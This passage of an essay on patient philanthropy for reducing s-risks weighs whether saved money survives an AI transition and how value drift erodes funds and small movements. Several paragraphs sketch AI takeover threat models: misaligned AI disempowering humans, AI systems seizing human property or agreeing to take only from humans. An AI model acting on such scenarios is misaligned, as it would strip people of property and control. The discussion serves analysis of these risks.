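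A fund for suffering reducers may also be less safe than an ordinary one. Bialkowski and Ronn distinguish regimes like Pinochet's Chile, where people could do business if they stayed out of politics, from regimes where property wasn't safe even for those who cooperated. An investor who wants a comfortable retirement can accept the first kind, but a fund that exists to influence laws on digital minds can't stay out of politics. It might keep its money but not be free to use it.

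### The dispute about capital after AGI

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024) argues that money will buy more than ever once AI can replace human labour, though some people expect it to stop mattering. Today even very rich people struggle to turn money into results, because the best people are hard to recognise and many of them care about things other than pay. Jeff Bezos started his space company, Blue Origin, two years before Elon Musk started SpaceX, and Blue Origin had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has achieved far more. Once AI can do the work of the best researcher, anyone who can afford the computers could run many copies of it, while people without money would lose their main source of bargaining power, which is their labour.

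Rudolf also doubts that governments will share out the wealth. He cites the historian Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler*, which concludes that large falls in inequality have come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and almost never from deliberate political choice. This finding is not very reassuring for savers, because an AI transition could bring several of these events at once.

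Rudolf also does not intend the essay as advice to save. He says he would be sad if a reader took a job in quantitative finance because of it. He thinks now is a great time to do something ambitious because the future world order is not yet fixed. That view is closer to an urgent strategy than a patient one.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong to claim that inequality tended to grow without limit in the past, but that it would do so once robots can do all the work. In the past, when the rich built up more capital, there were too few workers to make full use of it, so its returns fell and wages rose. This correction fails once machines no longer need workers. The share of income that goes to owners of capital, historically 20 to 40 per cent, would then rise towards 100 per cent. Nearly everything would eventually belong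 to those among the richest at the transition, or their heirs, who saved most and invested for long-term growth.

This would benefit patient funds. Trammell and Patel expect charitable trusts and foundations to receive a growing share of income, especially those that commit to spending slowly. American foundations have to pay out 5 per cent a year, but this matters little if returns are many times higher. Suppose a fund earns 30 per cent a year and spends nothing, while the world's wealth grows by 25 per cent a year because other owners spend part of their income. After thirty years, the fund's share of the world's wealth would more than triple.

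But a small fund that tripled its share of the world's wealth would still have a tiny share. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* restates Rudolf's argument as the claim that if everyone has equally good AI advisers, everyone's capital grows at the same rate, so shares of wealth stay fixed. Suppose the world's wealth is $500 trillion and a fund has $10 million, or one fifty-millionth of it. If a ban on cruel uses of digital minds would cost the minds' owners a thousandth of the world's wealth, or $500 billion, the fund could compensate them for only one fifty-thousandth of their loss.

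The fund would be much more useful for buying things whose price doesn't rise with the economy. If it grew a hundredfold and AI labour stayed cheap, it could buy a great deal of research. The fourth condition therefore matters most to savers who plan to outbid or compensate other owners, and much less to those who plan to study the problem and persuade people.

### Taxes, new forms of capital and property rights

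In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) picks out Trammell and Patel's claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital is then essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. If voters accept the second claim, patient funds become an obvious target. Trammell and Patel also discuss heavier taxes on large inheritances and a rule that would force individuals to spend a minimum each year, as foundations already must. A progressive tax might spare a $10 million fund, but a spending rule could force it to pay out before the time it was waiting for.

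Such taxes would be hard to enforce because capital can move to countries with lower rates, and it would move faster in an automated economy. In Trammell and Patel's example, an investor has equal amounts in two countries. One country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the lower-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade. At 100 per cent, this takes a year. Heavy taxation is therefore most likely if governments cooperate, which is also when they could most easily agree to protect digital minds.

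A deeper objection is that people might lose their capital without any seizure or tax. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that humanity is unlikely by default to live as a class of investors while AI runs a competitive economy, even if humans own all the capital at the start and there is no dramatic upheaval. A reader's comment on *Capital in the 22nd Century* summarises the reasons: fast technological change creates new forms of capital, investors can't easily buy an index that covers all of them, and AI systems will know more than people about which ones to own.

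Suppose humans own everything at first, and their investments grow by 20 per cent a year. If the whole economy grows by 50 per cent a year because AI systems own the most productive new businesses, the human share falls to about 11 per cent in ten years. This happens even though nobody has broken a law and humans are six times richer in absolute terms.

Trammell and Patel assume instead that AI advisers will invest for their human owners, and that everyone with the same budget will get equally good advice. They accept that some investors may profit from private knowledge early on, but expect that knowledge to lose value as the world changes. The disagreement is largely about whether the best AI systems will work for human owners or for themselves. Even with loyal advisers, investors need to know what they own. *Keeping Capital is the Challenge* argues that capital will keep its value through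 the transition only if reliable information remains available.

All of this assumes that somebody enforces property rights. Rudolf argues that states have treated their people well partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state whose economy and army ran on AI would no longer need them, and would have little to fear from a strike. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, say this view may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, above all the elderly, and these transfers need not stop.

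Both arguments are plausible, but unlike a charitable fund, the elderly can vote and have children who can vote. Trammell and Ho also distinguish owning capital from controlling it. As an extreme case, they imagine giving each citizen machines with a switch that lets the owner shut them down. Without something like this, a shareholder's rights depend on a court's ability to make a company obey, which in turn depends on whoever commands the police.

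Powerful AI systems might respect human property for selfish reasons. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi proposes letting AI systems own property, so that they have something to lose if the legal order collapses. Taking property by force would then be unattractive even when it was easy, because every owner would fear being next. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says this would hold even if humans contributed nothing and lived off their investments, because AI systems would leave them alone to avoid upsetting capital markets in general.

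History is a reason to doubt this. The Nazi state robbed Jews of their property while many other Germans went on trading and investing. Bialkowski and Ronn share Assadi's premise that an attack on some people's property can spread to everyone's, yet that danger did not stop the regimes they describe. AI systems could also reassure every AI owner by agreeing on a clear line, such as taking only from humans. Assadi's mechanism would work better if humans and AI systems owned the same companies, because their claims would be hard to separate.

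A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* accepts that property rights may not survive, but defends treating their survival as one of many possible scenarios. The commenter argues that if AI is misaligned, nobody gets anything. If companies align AI as they do today, it will follow their written specifications, and it would be surprising if these required it to redistribute all wealth. This seems right. Savings could survive in a fairly wide range of futures with aligned AI, but they would be nearly worthless if AI is misaligned.

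### When decision-makers do not need money

Saved money can also lose its influence even if courts still protect property. Suppose a company that earns trillions must choose between two designs for digital workers, one of which would cause them to suffer. A $10 million donation won't affect its choice. Similarly, a ruler with an AI army doesn't need campaign funds, so donors would have less influence.

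Savers would do best under the settlement that Baumann mentioned, in which power is divided partly by wealth, but this would require an unusual combination of conditions. Several parties must be strong enough to insist on a compromise, they must accept existing property as a basis for what each person deserves, and they must include small owners. For example, a deal among three governments and two companies could divide power by wealth and still exclude everyone with less than a trillion dollars.

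The value of savings also depends on how unusual the saver's aims are. A commenter on Rudolf's essay argued that money looks good for people whose aims are better served the more resources they have, and who don't expect whoever ends up in power to share those aims. Personal savings add less if the aims are altruistic and others are likely to sympathise with them. Most rulers would presumably oppose pointless torture without being paid to, but far fewer would protect simple digital minds that nobody finds appealing, so a saver's money would matter most for those minds.

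### How long other kinds of influence last

AI can make a researcher's knowledge worthless, even though nobody can seize it. Rudolf expects human achievement in the hard sciences to end within a few years, because AI improves fastest where it can check its answers. Trammell and Patel make a similar point about investors. The Knights Templar managed large sums in the Middle Ages, but in an automated economy they would be little better than anyone else at using AI advice.

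For suffering reducers, skill in running experiments will probably lose value first, perhaps before the transition is complete. Knowledge of which questions to ask should last longer. Rudolf is less certain that AI will displace intellectuals who spread moral ideas than that it will displace scientists, because ideas don't catch on only by being correct. He still fears that a flood of AI-written ideologies would drown out human ones.

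A group loses contacts as people change jobs. If a fifth of its contacts in government and AI companies leave their posts each year, about a third remain after five years. Contacts can also suddenly lose their value if decisions move elsewhere. Suppose 200 officials share a decision and a group knows 20 of them. If five people picked at random from the 200 take over, the group has about a 41 per cent chance of knowing at least one, but less than a 1 per cent chance of knowing a majority. Its real chances are probably worse, because outsiders usually know junior staff, who are less likely to be picked.

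There is a good argument that power will become concentrated in this way. Rudolf notes that a leader with an AI army no longer needs large numbers of people to obey orders. He also expects political skill inside organisations to become more valuable when AI employees supply the technical competence. Someone who already has a senior post at an AI company could therefore gain influence during the transition, while a well-connected outsider could lose it. Rudolf guesses that politics will be among the least affected careers, since most people want a human to do the job and politicians set the rules.

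Reputation may last longest because it doesn't depend on any one person keeping a job. A group that has kept its promises for twenty years has a record that a new minister, or a minister's AI adviser, can read. But a reputation for honesty helps only with people who want to cooperate, and a single scandal can quickly destroy it.

Savers can sometimes make their influence last by using it early. A researcher with a friend at an AI company might persuade the company to include a rule against cruelty to digital minds in its model specification, and the rule could remain after both people have moved on. This is direct work now, and saved money can't buy the same opportunity later if the company stops listening to outsiders.

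Rudolf's argument therefore has different implications for the two main patient strategies, training people and saving money. Trained people may be most useful just before the transition and much less useful afterwards, whereas money may be worth more afterwards if property survives. A movement that only trains people should expect to use them by the transition, while one that only saves money relies on courts and governments that it can do little to protect.

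### What a saver could do in four scenarios

If the transition is gradual and laws are still enforced, a fund could do most of what it can do now, and more cheaply. It could buy AI research, bring lawsuits, lobby parliaments and perhaps bid for space resources. The main dangers are taxes and dilution, and the fund would need to adjust its investments as new kinds of capital appear.

A state takeover would look more like the authoritarian regimes Bialkowski and Ronn describe. The rulers might leave a quiet fund alone but forbid it to campaign. It could still pay for research they considered harmless, and a trusted expert could privately make a proposal to an official. Money held abroad would help only if the other country stayed independent and the fund could still act there.

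If one company became dominant, the outcome would depend on whether it still answered to a government or to its shareholders. An early shareholder might be very rich but have no vote, because companies can issue non-voting shares. Trammell and Patel also note that private firms now hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000, so an ordinary fund might never have had the chance to invest. Contacts among the company's staff would be more useful than money, at least while it still needed human staff.

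If humans lose control altogether, savers can do nothing unless Assadi is right about property. People's only remaining influence would be through what they had already built into the AI systems, such as an absence of spite or a willingness to use surrogate goals.

A donor can combine these scenarios with the chance that s-risks are still unsettled in each. The probabilities in this table are invented.

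| Scenario | Chance of the scenario | Chance that s-risks are still unsettled | Chance that savings are usable if so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change under law | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| State takeover | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| One dominant company | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Human disempowerment | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The chance that savings are usable, averaged over all four scenarios in the last column, is 37 per cent. But a donor only needs savings in cases where there is still something to influence. The chance rises to 52 per cent when only those cases are counted, and the lawful scenario makes up 64 per cent of them.

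That is still too low for a fund meant to last until after the transition. With these numbers, s-risks have a 50 per cent chance of being settled early, which in the earlier example meant that savings had to be at least 80 per cent likely to be usable. Even if s-risks were certain to stay open under gradual, lawful change, the chance of usable savings would rise only to about 55 per cent, still below the threshold, which would fall to about 60 per cent. A donor who accepts these odds would do better to spend most of the fund before the transition, while it can still rely on familiar courts, contacts and companies.

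## Value drift in small movements and endowments

A fund can keep all its money through an AI transition and still do nothing about suffering, because the goals of the people who run it have changed. The four-factor comparison used an invented figure of 70 per cent for the chance that a surviving fund would still serve its founders' aims. The evidence on value drift is mostly about individual members of effective altruism, and none of it is about s-risks specifically.

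### Drift and changing one's mind

Value drift is a change in the aims of a person, movement or fund that its earlier self would not endorse on reflection. Many changes of aim are not drift. For example, a suffering reducer might start to care about insects after reading new evidence that insects feel pain, but their earlier self would probably have done the same given that evidence.

We can test a change in values by asking whether the person's earlier self, given plenty of time to think, would accept it based on the reasons alone, without the pressures that came with it (a salary, new friends, exhaustion). If so, the person has learned something; otherwise, they have drifted. In *When should an effective altruist donate?*, MacAskill mentions someone who decides, as their income rises, that people have no strong duty to give. If they had heard and rejected the same arguments when they were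 a poor student, the change is drift, because only their income is new.

People's later judgment of their own value drift is no substitute for their earlier judgment. A commenter on Joey Savoie's *Empirical data on value drift* (2018) points out that people often describe such a change as growing wiser, although their earlier selves would have called it unfortunate.

Value drift is harder to judge when people have children. Someone who devoted half their income to altruism might give a tenth after becoming a parent. Another commenter guesses that this person would still think the causes important but would now put their spouse and children first, and that their earlier self might not have been disappointed. Savoie says he wouldn't count it as value drift if a couple had always planned to have children and adjusted their lives in the expected ways.

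Researchers who leave s-risk work because of new arguments, as Clifton did over cluelessness, mostly pass the test. Clifton changed his mind after careful thought, and his earlier self would probably have wanted to hear the argument. A donor who thinks the argument is wrong still loses a researcher, but through disagreement rather than value drift. If the argument is right, the donor benefits from learning that their money may not be reducing suffering.

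It is harder to judge a researcher who joins an AI company to influence it and decides five years later that s-risks are too unlikely to worry about. They may have seen evidence that outsiders lack, but they may also have been swayed by owning shares and working with colleagues who never mention the subject. A possible test is whether they can describe evidence that would have persuaded them before they took the job.

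Small changes can each pass the test and still add up to drift. Savoie describes a fictional student, Alice, who is a composite of real cases. She lets her university group lapse during a difficult year, starts a relationship with someone who doesn't share her interest in charity, and takes a consulting job to gain experience. She puts off donating until she has settled in, then until she has savings, and ends up giving little more than 1 per cent. Each choice made sense at the time, but her student self would have been disappointed with the result, so the test has to cover the changes taken together.

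*Concrete ways to reduce risks of value drift and lifestyle* distinguishes value drift from lifestyle drift, in which people's circumstances make it harder to act on values they still hold. A donor loses the same work either way, but someone who has only moved to a city without like-minded people may return to the work if they find a job.

### How many people stay involved

Savoie looked at 38 people he had met in his first year in effective altruism. All had identified with the movement for at least six months and had taken some action, such as making a giving pledge or running a local group. He sorted them into rough "50 per cent" and "10 per cent" groups by how much of their lives they gave to it. After five years, 9 of the 16 people in the 50 per cent group and 8 of the 22 in the 10 per cent group were still about as involved as before.

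Savoie describes the losses as roughly 30 and 60 per cent, but his own counts give 44 and 64 per cent. He later estimated that about three quarters of those who left the top group had only dropped to the 10 per cent level, so perhaps 2 of the 16 gave up altogether. The sample is small and consists of people he knew and judged himself. He also suspects he stayed in touch with the more dedicated ones, in which case the true losses were larger.

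In *More empirical data on value drift*, Todd (2020) collected further estimates and counted people as lost only if they had left both the community and any career it considers high-impact. He and colleagues checked 69 names from a 2014 retreat and found that about 10 had dropped out after six years. Among the 24 speakers, only one had. Todd thinks that having friends and colleagues in the movement does more to keep people involved than how dedicated they say they are.

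Surveys cover more people but measure retention less directly. Hurford (2019), in *EA Survey 2018 Series*, compared the number of people who took earlier surveys with the number who later said they had joined by then, and guessed that about 60 per cent stay for four or five years. Matching email addresses across surveys gave only 16 per cent, but that method can't be measuring departures alone. Only 27 per cent of the people who gave an address in 2017 reappeared in 2018. If the movement lost 73 per cent of its members each year, about 2 per cent would remain after three years, yet 15 per cent of the 2015 addresses reappeared in 2018.

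Donation records cover a longer period. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, found that 59 per cent of people who had pledged a tenth of their income recorded a donation in the first year, and about 30 per cent did five years after pledging. In his model, the share levels off at 28 per cent.

| Group | What counted as loss | Period | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
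| 38 contacts (Savoie) | Noticeably less dedication | 5 years | 55% |
| 69 people at a retreat (Todd) | Leaving the community and its careers | 6 years | 14% |
| Survey respondents (Hurford) | Missing from a later survey | 4–5 years | about 40% |
| People who pledged a tenth (Whitfield) | No recorded donation | 5 years | about 70% |

The last row exaggerates the loss, because the pledge doesn't require anyone to record donations. Several commenters on *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization* said they still gave but didn't report it, including one who had kept the pledge for ten years. But Whitfield's surveys found no real sign that most non-reporters were giving. The levelling-off is also uncertain, because the charts in the visualisation suggest that reporting keeps falling by roughly 2 to 6 per cent a year after the first steep drop. In June 2026 Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*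 reported that pledgers were dropping out faster than it had previously estimated.

None of these figures separates drift from learning, because they don't record why people left. Hurford guesses that the reasons are mostly mundane, such as graduating, moving or having less time. For *Value drift in the effective altruism movement*, Jurczyk (2019) interviewed 18 members. Most reported no significant drift, and those who did often blamed burnout, competing values or losing touch with the community. Anyone who had left completely was unlikely to volunteer for an interview, and Jurczyk warns that the participants were more involved than average. Still, if new arguments were a common reason for leaving, they would probably feature more prominently in these accounts.

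Most of these rates are probably too low for suffering reducers. Savoie ignored changes of cause, and Todd would count someone who moved from s-risks to pandemic prevention as still involved. That person may do a lot of good but no longer does the work an s-risk donor funded.

### From a yearly rate to thirty years

Todd's overall guess is that 20 per cent of the roughly 2,000 most engaged members become less involved over five years, or about 4.4 per cent a year at a constant rate. At that rate, 64 per cent (0.8²) would still be fully involved after ten years and 26 per cent (0.8⁶) after thirty, which is about 13 people in a field of 50.

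A constant rate is probably too pessimistic for people who have already stayed a long time. For the most committed, Todd suggests that 10 per cent leave in the first five years, 7 per cent of those remaining leave in the next five, and 15 per cent of the rest leave over the following twenty. This leaves 71 per cent after thirty years, whereas a constant loss of 10 per cent every five years would leave 53 per cent. But nobody had been in the movement long enough to test the later figures.

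Todd also assumed that the movement would continue in something like its current form and noted that it had not yet had a major scandal. Two years later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and a court then convicted its founder, one of the movement's largest donors, of fraud.

Older movements offer some evidence about longer periods. *Retention in EA* cites a study of Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi in which several volunteers were murdered. About twenty years later, 48 per cent of the volunteers were active in some social movement, compared with 33 per cent of people who had applied but not taken part. The experience may have strengthened the volunteers' commitment, or the most committed applicants may have been the ones who went. A suffering reducer would also want to apply a much stricter standard than activity in some social movement.

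If a fund's aims drifted at the same 4.4 per cent a year, this would cancel most of its investment returns. Money that earns 5 per cent a year grows more than fourfold in thirty years, but with only a 26 per cent chance that the fund still serves its original aim, the expected gain is about 13 per cent. This is why drift belongs in the philanthropic discount rate. However, a fund's founders can bind it with rules that no individual would accept.

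### Three endowments

When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. He wanted the cities to lend the money at 5 per cent interest to married tradesmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship, because loans had helped him start out as a printer. After a hundred years, he wanted each city to spend most of its fund on public works and lend out the rest for another century. Franklin calculated that after the second century each fund would hold just over £4 million, or about $18 million at the exchange rate of his time.

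In 1990 Boston's fund held almost $5 million and Philadelphia's a little over $2 million. As factories replaced workshops, few young people met Franklin's conditions, and the managers had to find other uses for the money. Boston used part of its fund to set up a trade school and later devoted the whole fund to it. Philadelphia lent mostly to home buyers in its fund's last fifty years and then chose to spend the money on scholarships. Franklin might well have approved of a trade school, since it also helps young people into skilled work, but the mortgages are harder to reconcile with his aims.

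Edsel Ford, the son of the carmaker Henry Ford, started the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000. Its charter allowed it to support science, education and charity for the public welfare. The two men later bequeathed it about 90 per cent of the Ford Motor Company in non-voting shares, so the family avoided a huge tax bill and kept control of the company. By the 1950s the foundation was the richest in the world, and in the following decades it became a major funder of civil rights and other liberal causes.

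Edsel Ford's son, Henry Ford II, resigned as a trustee of the Ford Foundation in 1976. He complained that the foundation was funded by the profits of capitalism but showed little appreciation of capitalism in its grants. The founders had written down hardly any aims to drift from, although people often cite the foundation as a clear case of drift. Henry Ford might have hated much of the later work, but we don't know how Edsel would have reacted.

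Beryl Buck died in 1975 and left oil shares worth roughly $10 million to help the needy and support other charitable work in Marin County, near San Francisco. Four years later Shell bought the oil company, and by the mid-1980s the trust held nearly $400 million for one of the richest counties in the United States. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, asked a court to let it spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. It dropped the case in 1986, and a new foundation took over and kept the money in Marin.

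The court upheld the wording of Buck's will, but she might have wanted something different if she had known how much money there would be. She would have wanted the foundation's proposal if she mainly cared about helping people in need, but not if she mainly cared about Marin. The will supported both readings, and nobody could ask her which was right.

Three famous cases are poor evidence of how often endowments drift, because people remember them for their odd outcomes. They do show that an endowment can survive legally without staying faithful to its founder's aims. A fund for "improving the long-term future" could follow the Ford pattern and pay for large, mostly happy populations in space without violating its charter. A fund tied to one bargaining method for language models could become outdated, as Franklin's fund for apprentices did when factories took over.

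### Why an unusual value is at risk, and what may protect it

In a field of fewer than 50 people, a few departures can change an organisation's aims, and replacements who share an unusual value are hard to find. Suppose a group of ten people all want above all to prevent s-risks. Two leave each year at random, and the group replaces them with recruits from the wider field of AI safety, one in four of whom shares its aim. After five years, just under half the staff share it, although nobody has changed their mind.

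When a field depends on one funder, it can also be redirected if that person changes their mind. Larger allies can absorb a small movement without meaning to. If AI safety donors will pay for research on malicious personas but not on cruel threats, a group short of money will do more research on personas. Its staff may still care about s-risks even as their work becomes indistinguishable from other AI safety research.

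But people who take up such an unpopular cause have usually thought hard about it, and they gain little money or status by joining. A commenter on Savoie's post who had interviewed effective altruists distinguished those who joined through friends from those who already held the movement's values. Those who joined through friends seemed more likely to drift when their social circle changed, but often held senior posts, while the others tended to work alone. A cause with few social attractions will probably recruit more people who already share its values.

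This protection is weaker if Todd is right that friends keep people involved, since members of a tiny movement have few like-minded friends nearby. It may also fade if money from AI companies arrives. Once s-risk work offers good salaries and a route to well-known AI labs, it will attract people who would have joined any well-funded part of AI safety. A movement that expects this should choose its trustees before it becomes rich.

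### Remedies and what they cost

A binding charter prevents later managers from pursuing something else, but it also stops them from changing course for good reasons. This is less of a problem if the charter fixes the aim and leaves the method open. For example, it could require the fund to reduce severe suffering, in artificial minds as well as animals and people, without naming any technique. The charter also needs a fallback, such as giving the money to farmed animals, in case the trustees conclude that nobody can tell which actions reduce s-risks. If the fallback is too generous, trustees may be tempted to use it whenever the original aim becomes inconvenient.

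A fixed spending date leaves less time for values to drift, but the date may fall just before the best opportunity, or well after the AI transition. Trustees could be allowed to spend early, but to extend the date only if they give a written reason and an outside group with the same aims agrees.

Donor-advised funds keep donors from taking the money back for themselves, but not from choosing a different charity. They are also a poor fit for some s-risk work, because they generally pay only registered charities and can't simply support an independent researcher. MacAskill mentions a stricter device, borrowing to give now, which commits donors to repaying the debt later whether or not they still feel generous. But because the money has already been given, they can't redirect it if they learn something important.

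A board of several trustees is less likely to drift from its original aim than a single trustee, at least for a while. If each trustee has a 36 per cent chance of drifting within ten years, independently of the others, the chance that a majority of five will drift is only 25 per cent. Over thirty years, each trustee's chance rises to 74 per cent and the majority's to 88 per cent, so a board needs to replace its members while most still hold the original aim. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because trustees read the same essays and talk to each other. Requiring unanimity would make drift harder but could keep the fund from acting during a few months of rapid AI progress.

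Founders give up almost no flexibility by writing down their reasoning. If they explain why they chose their aim, which arguments they had already rejected and what would change their minds, later trustees can apply those criteria instead of guessing. The court case over Beryl Buck's bequest might have been avoided if she had left a page explaining what to do if it became worth forty times as much. Such a document can't restrain trustees who ignore it, so it works best alongside a rule that delays any change of aim for a year and gives someone who opposes the change the right to reply. Some commenters on Savoie's post see commitment devices as a failure to cooperate with one's future self. That objection is much weaker against a written explanation than against loans and rigid charters.

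### Drift after urgent spending

Donors can't avoid value drift by spending quickly. A grant to a new charity pays for staff, a reputation and contacts, which the charity may later use for other aims. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations and created a company for outside investors four years later. Its leaders argued that its mission required far more money than donors would give, while some early supporters considered the change a betrayal. Either way, the early donors had no saved money left to respond with.

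A fair comparison therefore includes drift both when giving now and when waiting. Suppose a donor can pay for ten years of steady work by a charity whose aims drift at 4.4 per cent a year. On average, about 82 per cent of that work will serve the original aim. If the donor instead puts the money in a fund that drifts at the same rate and spends it all in the tenth year on something that takes effect at once, the chance that it serves the original aim is 64 per cent. Drift then makes waiting 22 per cent less valuable than giving now, rather than the 36 per cent found by counting only the fund's drift. If the fund's money would also go to a charity with ten years of work ahead, that work would drift too, and waiting would again be 36 per cent less valuable.

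Some urgent spending carries little risk of value drift. A published proof stays the same even if its author's views change, and a treaty clause can outlast the group that lobbied for it. Movement-building carries the most risk because it aims to recruit people who will make their own decisions.
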